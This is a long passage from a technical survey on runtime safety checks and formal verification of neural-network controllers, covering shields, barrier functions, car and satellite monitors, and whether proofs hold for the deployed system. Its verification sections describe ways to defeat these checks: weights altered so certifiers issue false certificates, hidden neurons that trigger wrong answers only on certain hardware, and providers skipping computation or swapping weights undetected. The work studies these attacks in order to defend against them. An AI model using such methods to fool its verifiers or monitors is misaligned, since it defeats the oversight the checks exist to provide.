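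Engineers don't always have to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that run-time checks can replace this step, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how a system can manage without a verified backup. The system stores the most recent trajectory it has found to be safe and can return to it at any time, so it still has a safe plan if the backup fails to produce a new one.

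### Shields computed from rules

One formula gives the recovery region for the braking car. When several rules interact, an algorithm can compute the region and build a shield from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, this rule reads

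$$G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

where $G$ means "always" and each $X$ means "one second later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The algorithm treats control as a game. The controller sets the valve, and its opponent, the surroundings, picks any inflow and outflow within the limits. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. The states from which it can always win are found by elimination:

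1. Start with all states that don't break a rule.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead out of the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

The controller can obey the rules forever from any of the remaining states. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is one of these.

The tank's game has 602 states, and the resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and raise the level from 93 to 99. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The algorithm derived both thresholds by looking ahead, since neither appears in the rules.

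Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a broken rule. But these proofs hold only for the model. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. The shield isn't designed to handle such cases, because the algorithm counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller.

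The method also requires the rules in advance, which is a problem for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues divide such a robot's field of view into cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Even their coarsest grid has 400 cells, giving 2<sup>400</sup> possible arrangements, too many to prepare a shield for each. Instead, they compute one shield per cell before deployment, which takes 3 to 19 minutes in total depending on the grid. At run time, the program combines the shields for the occupied cells by keeping only the actions that all of them permit. It then removes dead ends, because the robot may be able to avoid either of two obstacles but not both.

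Combining shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The simulated robot moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real one might need the next shield before it is ready. The robot could keep using its old shield in the meantime, because each shield treats everything outside the field of view as an obstacle and so keeps the robot within an area it has already seen. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues also have the robot keep its old shield when the new surroundings don't allow a valid one, until a later one works. They prove that this is safe if the obstacles stand still.

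Where the shield itself is slow, Corsi and colleagues' verification-guided shielding can reduce the cost by calling it only outside certified regions.

### Correcting a command gradually

If a command is a number, such as a speed, the system can often reduce it slightly instead of handing control to a backup. A control barrier function is a way to calculate how much to reduce it. The function $B$ gives every state a number, which is negative for all unsafe states and zero or more for the states the system may start in. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state the remaining condition, which must hold wherever $B$ is not negative:

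$$\frac{dB}{dt} + \alpha(B) \ge 0$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition allows $B$ to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it can't fall any further, so the system never becomes unsafe.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. Let $d$ be its distance in metres and $v$ its speed towards the wall. A suitable barrier function is $B = d - 0.5$, which changes at the rate $-v$. With the simplest choice, $\alpha(B) = B$ per second, the condition becomes

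$$-v + (d - 0.5) \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le d - 0.5$$

At 0.8 m from the wall, the speed limit is 0.3 m/s. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 0.7 m/s to 0.3 m/s, but leaves a proposed 0.2 m/s or a command to back away unchanged. A robot that always drives at the limit is 30 cm from the forbidden zone at first, 11 cm after one second and 4 cm after two, but it never reaches the zone. The check takes one subtraction and one comparison.

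This calculation assumes that the filter updates the speed often enough. With an update every 0.1 seconds, the robot moves 3 cm at 0.3 m/s before the limit drops to 0.27 m/s. If the filter ran only every two seconds, the robot would move 60 cm and end up 20 cm from the wall.

The calculation also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. If it can slow down by only 0.5 m/s every second, stopping from 0.7 m/s takes 49 cm. A robot already moving that fast at 0.8 m would come to rest 31 cm from the wall, whatever the filter did. A heavier robot therefore needs a barrier function that includes its stopping distance, such as

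$$B = d - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $a$ is its strongest braking. For this robot $B$ is already negative at 0.8 m and 0.7 m/s, so the filter would have had to act earlier. The same reasoning determined when the braking car had to switch to its backup.

### Checking a car's plan

In traffic, obstacles move, and their exact paths are not known in advance. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, calculated the areas that an automated car and other road users could occupy, and considered a plan safe if these areas never overlapped. They demonstrated the method in test drives. However, the area another vehicle could occupy grows quickly with time, so a check covering several seconds may reject reasonable plans.

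Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, deal with this by attaching an escape manoeuvre to each plan. In every planning cycle, the car's software does the following:

1. Any planner, including a learned one, proposes a motion. It usually relies on what other road users will most likely do.
2. A prediction program computes the areas that others could occupy at each moment while obeying traffic rules.
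3. The verifier finds the last point on the proposed motion from which the car can still escape. It then plans the escape, by braking or swerving, so that the car ends up in a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
4. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed motion up to that point. Otherwise it stays on the last verified plan, including that plan's escape.

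The car starts parked, which is safe. From then on it always has a verified escape maneuver, so it can remain safe even if it never finds another plan. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Althoff and two colleagues call this property legal safety, which means the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the rules.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series on a closed test site, and the car remained safe in all of them. For safety, they used foam for the stationary obstacles and simulated the movements of other road users. The table shows three of the experiments.

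| Situation | Proposed motion | Escape | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam car in the lane | Random speeds and swerves, up to about 10 m/s | Braked to a stop just in front of it | 13 ms |
| Simulated car cuts in and brakes hard | Constant 12.6 m/s | Swerved onto the shoulder | 26 ms |
| Pedestrian steps into the lane | Acceleration towards 13.9 m/s | Swerved into the next lane, then stopped | 23 ms |

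These times are short enough for a planner that runs 20 times a second, but they come from a desktop processor, though it ran at reduced speed. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Tungka and colleagues (2026) have since run a small backup planner on an embedded computer built for cars. They argue that existing online verification can detect a bad plan but cannot actively keep the car safe if the main planner fails, and they call their planner a first step.

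To find out how often the verifier would intervene in real traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives on a 17 km route near Munich with a human at the wheel. Afterwards, they checked the driver's commands as if a planner had proposed them. A check took about 36 ms on average. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed.

| Cause of the failed check | Number | Classified as |
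|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain sensor information | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | Justified |
| Prediction didn't include right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| Solver missed an escape that existed | 14 | Unjustified |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

With drives averaging 23 minutes, the 1.6% failure rate amounts to more than four failures a minute. Consecutive failures can belong to one event, as all seven in the last row did. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Only 29 of the 101 failures involved a short following distance or a pedestrian, so the "justified" share seems too high. Adding right-of-way rules to the prediction could prevent up to a third of the failures, but the car's safety would then depend on other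 drivers giving way.

### When the barrier function is a network

A barrier function is easy to write for a wall but much harder to write for a system with many interacting variables, so researchers train neural networks to serve as barrier functions. Such a network is small compared with a vision model, but someone still has to verify that it meets the conditions, and most of the effort in offline verification goes to states the system will never visit.

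Henzinger and colleagues check only the states that the system could reach soon. Their example is a satellite approaching another in orbit, with three coordinates for its relative position and three for its velocity. At each step, the monitor calculates every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time, given the limits of its thrusters. If none of them is unsafe, the check is finished. Otherwise, the monitor finds where the barrier function equals zero and checks the conditions on the parts of that boundary the satellite could reach. Each part corresponds to one on-off pattern of the neurons, so checking it requires only a small set of linear inequalities. If a condition fails on any part, the monitor raises a warning, which can trigger a fallback.

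The monitor needs a model of the satellite's motion and the limits of its commands, but no access to the controller. The table compares the monitor with offline verification of the same barrier functions. The last two columns are for a 20-second look-ahead.

| Barrier network | Offline verification | Monitor's average time per step | Runs with a warning (of 323) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 50 s | 4.1 ms | 0 |
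| 4 layers of 8 | Proved in 253 s | 8.2 ms | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | No result after 2 hours | 4.0 ms without a warning, 7.8 ms with one | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | Violation found in 6 s | 4.4 ms without a warning, 8.9 ms with one | 181 |

Across all the tests, the average time stayed below 16 ms, while the satellite gets a new command every 100 ms. For the third network, the monitor found violations that offline verification had not found in two hours. For the first two, offline verification had taken a few minutes to give a guarantee for all states.

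A warning means the barrier function is wrong somewhere the satellite could reach, but it might never go there. With a look-ahead of 4 seconds instead of 20, the monitor raised warnings in only 5 runs for each of the two larger networks. But the look-ahead has to cover two observation intervals plus the time the fallback needs. For example, if the monitor observes the satellite every 0.1 seconds and a safe retreat takes 5 seconds, the look-ahead must be at least 5.2 seconds.

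The guarantee also requires every check to finish within one observation interval, which an average time can't establish. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks take longer near the boundary, where there are more parts to examine, and that a satellite already close to leaving the safe set may not have enough time for its fallback to work.

### What the check takes for granted

A proof that an action is safe can be relied on only if its model of motion is accurate. On a wet road where the braking car can slow by only 2 m/s every second, it needs 28 m to stop instead of 15.5 m, and a monitor that uses the dry-road distance will switch too late. The driving experiments with the BMW used a maximum speed of 2 m/s to predict where pedestrians could go, so a child running at 3 m/s could leave the predicted area and enter the car's path.

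The assumption that people obey traffic law can fail in the same way. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, tested the method on a recorded scene in which a man looking at his phone walks into the road. Under the standard definition of legal safety, pedestrians may not cross in front of passing vehicles, so the prediction would have excluded the man's crossing. Pek removed the rule for this scene, and the car slowed down in time. He suggests that a separate prediction module could determine when to drop such rules. The car's safety would then also depend on that module being correct.

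Errors in perception are harder to guard against because the check uses the same information about the surroundings as the planner. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the prediction program reserves no space for them. The verifier then correctly proves that the planned path avoids every obstacle on its list, even if the path runs into the pedestrian.

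Engineers can allow for an error if they know how large it can be. If the wall robot's distance reading may be up to 2 cm too long, the filter can subtract 2 cm and set the limit at 0.28 m/s instead of 0.3. But if a fault makes every reading 30 cm too long, the robot will approach to within 20 cm of the wall while the filter reports that the robot is obeying the rule. A margin of error also doesn't help with an object the robot fails to detect.

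A second perception system can help if it fails in different situations from the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating a learned component offers little protection, because the copies can share design faults. It recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, and applies the Simplex idea to perception by pairing a learned system with a safety system. For example, a car could brake for any solid object in its laser scan, even if the camera network doesn't recognise it.

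*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that a Simplex system is safe only if the backup and the monitor both run correctly in every control cycle, and that the original design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. If all three share a computer and its operating system freezes, the car loses its main controller and its backup together.

### What repeated overrides do to the task

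A safe system can still fail at its job. If the wall robot's charging station is 0.4 m from the wall, the network will keep proposing to move forward and the filter will block it until the battery is empty. Even when the robot can reach its goal, overrides slow it down. Driving as fast as the filter allows, it needs 3.4 seconds to get from 0.8 m to 0.51 m from the wall, instead of 0.4 seconds at 0.7 m/s. Doubling $\alpha$ halves the time to 1.7 seconds but lets the robot approach the wall faster, which leaves less room for slow brakes and delayed readings. Among the FEARL versions, the one with the most overrides also had the largest drop in success rate.

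Pek's results for cars are more encouraging. One of the planners in the thesis ignored all other traffic, so the verifier had to intervene often. In a recorded left turn, the car stopped at the intersection for less than two seconds before completing the turn, but it braked at up to 6 m/s², which passengers would notice. In the scene with the pedestrian, control kept switching between the planner and the escape manoeuvres. The car averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with a planner that took the pedestrian into account. TUM (2020), the university where Pek and Althoff did this work, quotes Althoff as saying that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations. But each of these two scenes lasts only about ten seconds, which is too short to tell whether a constantly overridden planner would reach its destination.

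Engineers can reduce the performance lost to overrides by letting the controller and the safety component exchange more information. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the network rank its actions so that the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one instead of an arbitrary substitute. The shield can also give the network a list of safe actions before it chooses.

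Training with the shield in place helps the network learn to do its task within the rules. If the training also penalises each override, the network learns to propose fewer unsafe actions. It may still propose some after training, so the shield has to stay on.

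## Checking that the proof still applies to the running system

A braking monitor designed for dry roads switches too late on wet roads, even if its proof contains no mistake. Proofs about neural networks also depend on assumptions. Suppose engineers have proved that the robot's steering network never chooses to drive forward when the front reading is under 30 cm. The proof is about a mathematical function, but the robot runs a program on a chip and feeds it readings from a real sensor. The table lists what must be true for the proof to cover the robot.

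| The proof assumes that | This fails if | Check before release | Check while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network calculates exactly | rounding changes a decision | Include rounding errors in the proof; fix the precision, software and hardware | At start-up, compare outputs on stored test inputs |
| the verifier is correct | it has a bug | Run it on networks with planted counterexamples; have a separate program check its proof | None |
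| this is the network that was verified | someone updates or swaps it | Record a fingerprint of the files | Compare fingerprints; if someone else runs the network, ask for attestation or a cryptographic proof |
| inputs lie in the proved range | a sensor fails or its units change | Write down units and limits | Compare every input with its limits |
| inputs describe the world accurately | conditions differ from those in the test data | Measure errors on realistic data | Flag unusual inputs; compare predictions with later measurements |

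### Rounding

Most networks run in floating point, a number format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, adding 1 to 2<sup>24</sup> (16,777,216) gives 2<sup>24</sup> again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The order of the terms in a sum can therefore change the result. Evaluated left to right, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> gives 0 and 2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 gives 1.

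In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether such errors can produce false certificates from the certifier that Tobler and colleagues wrote in Dafny. The certifier does its own calculations exactly, but its proof assumes that the network does too. Like all checks based on a Lipschitz constant, it overestimates how much the scores can change, and this safety margin might have been large enough to cover the rounding errors.

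A certificate can be false for the running system, but on ordinary networks the consequences are negligible. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers, all at radii between 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. People use these classifiers at radii at least 70,000 times larger, where an attack on every certified test image found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the networks to magnify the rounding. The altered digit classifier adds one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the combined effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost completely, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same because it doesn't depend on added constants. But single-precision numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a neuron's value of 0.03 disappears when the million is added. The rounding error in the scores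 grew about a millionfold.

The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before the change, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classifies differently. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates issued. These are minimum counts, since the attack may have missed some. This matters to anyone who certifies a downloaded network, because the supplier of the weights can make such a change with almost no loss of accuracy.

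A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray's repair keeps the constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. It certifies a prediction if, for every rival class,

$$m - L\,\varepsilon - (E_{\text{here}} + E_{\text{near}}) > 0$$

$m$ is the winner's lead over the rival as the network computed it, $L$ bounds how fast the exact lead can change, and $\varepsilon$ is the required radius. $E_{\text{here}}$ is the largest rounding error the lead can have at the current input, and $E_{\text{near}}$ is the largest it can have at any input within the radius. Subtracting $E_{\text{here}}$ from $m$ gives a lower limit on the exact lead at the current input. Subtracting $L\varepsilon$ extends that limit to the exact lead at nearby inputs, and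 subtracting $E_{\text{near}}$ gives a lower limit on the lead the network will compute there.

For example, if the lead is 0.6, $L$ is 1.414 and the radius is 0.4, the first two terms leave 0.034. The prediction remains certified if the two rounding errors add up to less than that.

The certifier bounds these errors layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error that reaches it, and adds a new error proportional to the size of the numbers it handles. The certifier also confirms that no number can become too large for the format. The table shows the share of test inputs that still receive a certificate.

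| Test set | Assuming exact arithmetic | Including rounding | Including rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| Particle-physics events | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

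For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured how far its values differed from those in single precision. This gives a tighter limit than a worst-case calculation, but takes 5 to 16 milliseconds per input instead of 2 to 8. Murray intends it for certification before deployment.

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, which on CIFAR-10 averages 207 times the certified radius. The ratio is 35 for the 62-class character set, where a network of the same architecture lost only 1.2 percentage points. GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, did much worse. Its share of CIFAR-10 images both correctly classified and certified fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray left out part of the rounding in GPUPoly's favour.

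The new certifier correctly approved nothing on the altered networks, but it also approves nothing in half precision, a 16-bit format, because the possible errors become too large. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof-checking system, but wrote the certifier itself in ordinary Python, so its code is unproved. The Dafny certifier has proved code but assumes that networks use exact arithmetic.

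### Same network, different machine

The same file can behave differently on two machines because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. Graphics processors split a long sum into parts and add them in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit this. One neuron adds 512 ones, adds a large number such as 2<sup>24</sup>, then subtracts that number. Adding in that order gives 512. If the large number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The rest of the network can use this neuron as a switch that triggers wrong answers only on certain machines.

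A digit classifier with a switch that detects numerical precision classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another, with a switch that detects the order of addition, classified 0.11% correctly on a graphics processor when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. All ten verifier set-ups that Szász and colleagues tested wrongly certified images for the precision-sensitive network and for a network with an especially rare trigger, which none of the team's test machines set off.

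Murray's bound on a sum holds for any order of addition, so a certifier built on it should refuse to certify networks whose answers depend on that order. So far, the method works only for fully connected networks, and it assumes standard rounding rules that some chips don't follow. Szász and colleagues expect verifiers to need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations, because covering every possible order would take too much computation.

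Quantization saves memory and time by storing weights with fewer bits, which changes their values. A proof about the original network doesn't cover the quantized one, so engineers should quantize before verifying. If the quantized network calculates only with whole numbers, the order of addition no longer affects the total, as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

The practical approach for a floating-point network is to fix the precision, library version, hardware and batch size, and to repeat the release checks whenever one of them changes. At start-up, a program can run a few hundred stored inputs and compare the outputs bit by bit with recorded ones. This catches accidental changes, but misses any that don't alter the outputs for the stored inputs.

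The organisers of VNN-COMP faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. They used to accept violations within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another disproved it, and both could be right. In 2026, as Ladner and colleagues explain, a counterexample counted against tools that had claimed a proof only if it violated the exact specification in the organisers' fixed software environment. A tool whose counterexample was valid only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs still got its points. This rule makes borderline cases reproducible, but it does not settle what the exact network would do.

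### Bugs in the verifier

Eight of the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT gave 94. These counts may miss false proofs on hard problems, where no other tool found a counterexample.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers for bugs by planting counterexamples in networks. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points by a tiny margin while classifying everything around those points correctly. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must have a bug.

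Three of the four tools tested had bugs. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly reported that they had proved all nine properties with planted counterexamples. Both tools use the same library to compute bounds. For a layer that averages small windows of an image, the library assumed that the windows never overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code, so reviewers should choose a second tool with a different code base.

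The 2023 version of the verifier Marabou claimed proofs for 19 of 20 image-transformer cases with planted counterexamples. That year it had also reported proofs for every transformer query in VNN-COMP, and these results later turned out to be wrong. Its developers suspect a problem in how it used an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. Most networks in SoundnessBench revealed no verifier bugs. Passing SoundnessBench is good evidence only for the types of layer it includes. Engineers can use the same training method to plant counterexamples in networks like their own.

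### Checking the proof instead of the program

Proving a whole verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), because a verifier is a large program that runs on several platforms. Instead, the verifier can output its proof for a much smaller program, a proof checker, to check. A bug in the verifier then at worst produces a proof that the checker rejects.

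The checker for Marabou's proofs relies on the Farkas lemma. Once the verifier has split a problem until every ReLU is fixed as on or off, each remaining case is a list of linear inequalities that a counterexample would have to satisfy. If no input satisfies them all, then by the lemma, some non-negative multiples of the inequalities add up to an impossible one, such as $0 \le -1$. The verifier supplies the multipliers, so the checker only has to multiply and add.

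The absolute-value network from the second section, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, gives a small example. The property to prove is $y \le 1.2$. For $x \ge 0$, the network computes $y = x$, so a counterexample would need to satisfy

$$x \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -x \le -1.2$$

Multiplying both by 1 and adding them gives $0 \le -0.2$, which is false, so this half contains no counterexample. For $x \le 0$, the inequalities are $-x \le 1$ and $x \le -1.2$, which also add to $0 \le -0.2$. The complete proof is the split at 0 and a pair of multipliers for each half. The checker also confirms that the two halves cover the whole range, since a verifier could otherwise leave out the case it failed to prove.

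For larger networks, these proofs can become too large to be practical. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reduces their size by removing facts that the verifier derived but didn't need. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

The proof checker built into Marabou uses floating-point numbers, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so rounding could make it accept a false proof. Researchers have also written a checker in Imandra, a language that allows exact calculation and in which they can prove the checker itself correct. But the inequalities still describe the network as it would run with exact arithmetic. A checked proof therefore removes doubts about the verifier, but a method like Murray's is still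 needed to account for rounding in the deployed network.

### Confirming which network is running

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that produces the same string. Engineers can record the hash of the verified network and have the robot compare it with the hash of its own network file each time it starts.

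The hash should also cover the code that prepares the inputs. If an update makes the laser driver report centimetres instead of metres, the network receives 20 instead of 0.20 for a wall 20 cm away. The robot then treats the wall as if it were 20 metres away, even though the network file hasn't changed. Any change to the weights requires verifying the network again, unless an earlier proof covers the change.

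A hash is enough if the owner controls the machine. If another company runs the network, it can report the right hash while using different weights. Hardware attestation makes this harder. As the machine starts, a chip measures each piece of software and signs the result with a key that the software can't read. A server can then withhold the key to the encrypted weights until the measurements match the approved ones. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published such a scheme in June 2025 but described it as an early sketch.

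Song (2026) stresses in *FlashProve-Next* that users of attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer, including its keys and firmware. They also need a chip that supports attestation. Nvidia's guarantee for its H100 processor excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which the machine's owner is well placed to carry out.

The cryptographic certificate of origin from the first section does not require trusting the hardware. If its proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights except that they produced the output. Until recently, such proofs took far too long for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and a specialised system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion. Proofs for small models still take minutes on ordinary processors, according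 to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One token | 2,646 s | *DiFR* |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | One pass through the model | 803 s | *DiFR* |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One inference with zkLLM | 388 s | Anchuri and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads | 526 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
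| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, 16 billion used per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | Solberg |

The systems in the table run on different hardware and prove different things, so time per parameter and token is the fairest measure of progress. By that measure, Solberg's system, Sable, is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

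FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, handles the largest model in the table. At 111 tokens per second, a batch of 24 takes about 3.7 minutes, so a single user would wait much longer than 9 seconds. By default, FlashProve checks only that one token is the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text, while Sable checks every token of a reply. But FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge and take up about 19 MB. Sable's take up 141 MB for 4,096 tokens, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

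Like Sable, FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model. Unless the provider serves that version, the proof doesn't apply to the running model. Song's alternative leaves the provider's software as it is, records intermediate values, and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within a rounding tolerance. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples, and lowering the limit from 50% to 10% multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

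Anyone who holds the weights can use checks that take less computation. For example, a company that rents computers to run its own model can repeat some requests on a trusted machine and compare the results. Anchuri and colleagues propose a protocol in which the provider commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals only those along a path through the network. A client can check these in 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a zkLLM proof, but gets a weaker guarantee.

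None of these methods can show that a model behaves well. The digit classifiers that Lorenz and colleagues corrupted with white squares would pass all of them, because the corrupted weights did produce the wrong answers. Proof that an output came from particular weights becomes useful for safety when someone has separately proved a property of those weights. Both proofs must then concern the same function, down to the number format.

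### Keeping inputs within the proved range

If the proof covers front readings from 0 to 1 metre, its guarantee does not apply to a reading of 1.2 metres. A range check compares each input with the limits in the specification and triggers the fallback if any input is outside them. For the robot's nine inputs, this takes 18 comparisons. In a system with stored certified regions, the lookup already performs this check.

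A range check can miss a failed calculation, depending on how it is written. Such a calculation can produce the special value "not a number", and every comparison with it is false. A program that rejects a reading if it is below 0 or above 1 will therefore let this value through, but one that accepts a reading only if it is at least 0 and at most 1 will block it.

Some programs replace an out-of-range reading with the nearest permitted value. The proof then applies to the network's output, but the output may not suit the situation. For example, treating a distance of 1.2 metres as 1 metre makes the robot more cautious, while treating −5, an error code on some sensors, as 0 makes it stop for an obstacle that may not exist.

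Range checks can't detect a wrong value that looks normal. Suppose the robot has a second forward-facing sensor, and the two usually agree to within 5 cm. Readings of 0.4 and 0.9 metres are both within range, but the 50 cm gap between them suggests that one sensor has failed. For images, range checks are almost useless, since even pure noise passes them.

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike those in the training data. A common design measures how far the values in one of the network's later layers are from the values for known images. If engineers set the threshold so that 99% of ordinary test images pass, the detector raises a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary images, or about 360 times an hour at ten decisions a second.

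The share of unusual images a detector catches is much harder to determine. Engineers can test it on fog, snow or a dirty lens, but not on conditions nobody thought of. Two images can also produce similar values in a late layer because the network ignores the difference between them, and an attacker who knows the detector can look for such images. Detectors are therefore useful as an additional alarm, but a proof doesn't extend to a new input just because the input passes the detector.

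### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to a network's predictions, using examples with known answers. It works with any network and needs no access to the weights.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. Engineers run it on 19 new images whose true distances they have measured. The three largest errors are 21, 14 and 12 cm. For a margin that holds 90% of the time, they take the error in position

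$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$$

counting from the smallest, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ the permitted share of misses. The 18th of 19 errors is 14 cm. If the network now estimates 80 cm, the system reports a distance between 66 and 94 cm.

This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. It exceeds 14 cm only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

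The 90% is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over new images. With 19 examples, there is an 8% chance that the margin will cover less than 80% of future images. With 999 examples, the true coverage will usually be within two percentage points of 90%. Stricter margins also need more examples, at least 999 for 99.9% coverage. With exactly 999, the margin is the largest error among them.

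More examples don't turn an average guarantee into a guarantee for each image. Suppose 90% of images are taken in daytime, all with errors below 14 cm, and 10% at night, all with errors above 14 cm. A 14 cm margin then covers 90% of all images, as guaranteed, but none taken at night, so a robot that relies on it after dark will be wrong every time. Engineers can calibrate a separate margin for night-time images if they think of the distinction and have enough examples. But dividing the images into more groups still doesn't provide a guarantee for an individual input, as a proof or an online certificate can.

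The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of inputs changes. If the robot moves to a site where half its driving is at night, the 14 cm margin covers only 50% of images. Large errors have become more common, so a new error is no longer equally likely to take any of the 20 places. Attackers can cause the same problem by choosing difficult inputs.

One mode of the tool NNV uses conformal prediction to handle larger networks, but Kaulen and colleagues note that this mode gives only probabilistic guarantees. If it finds no violation, counterexamples may still exist, and they may be common under conditions that its samples didn't represent.

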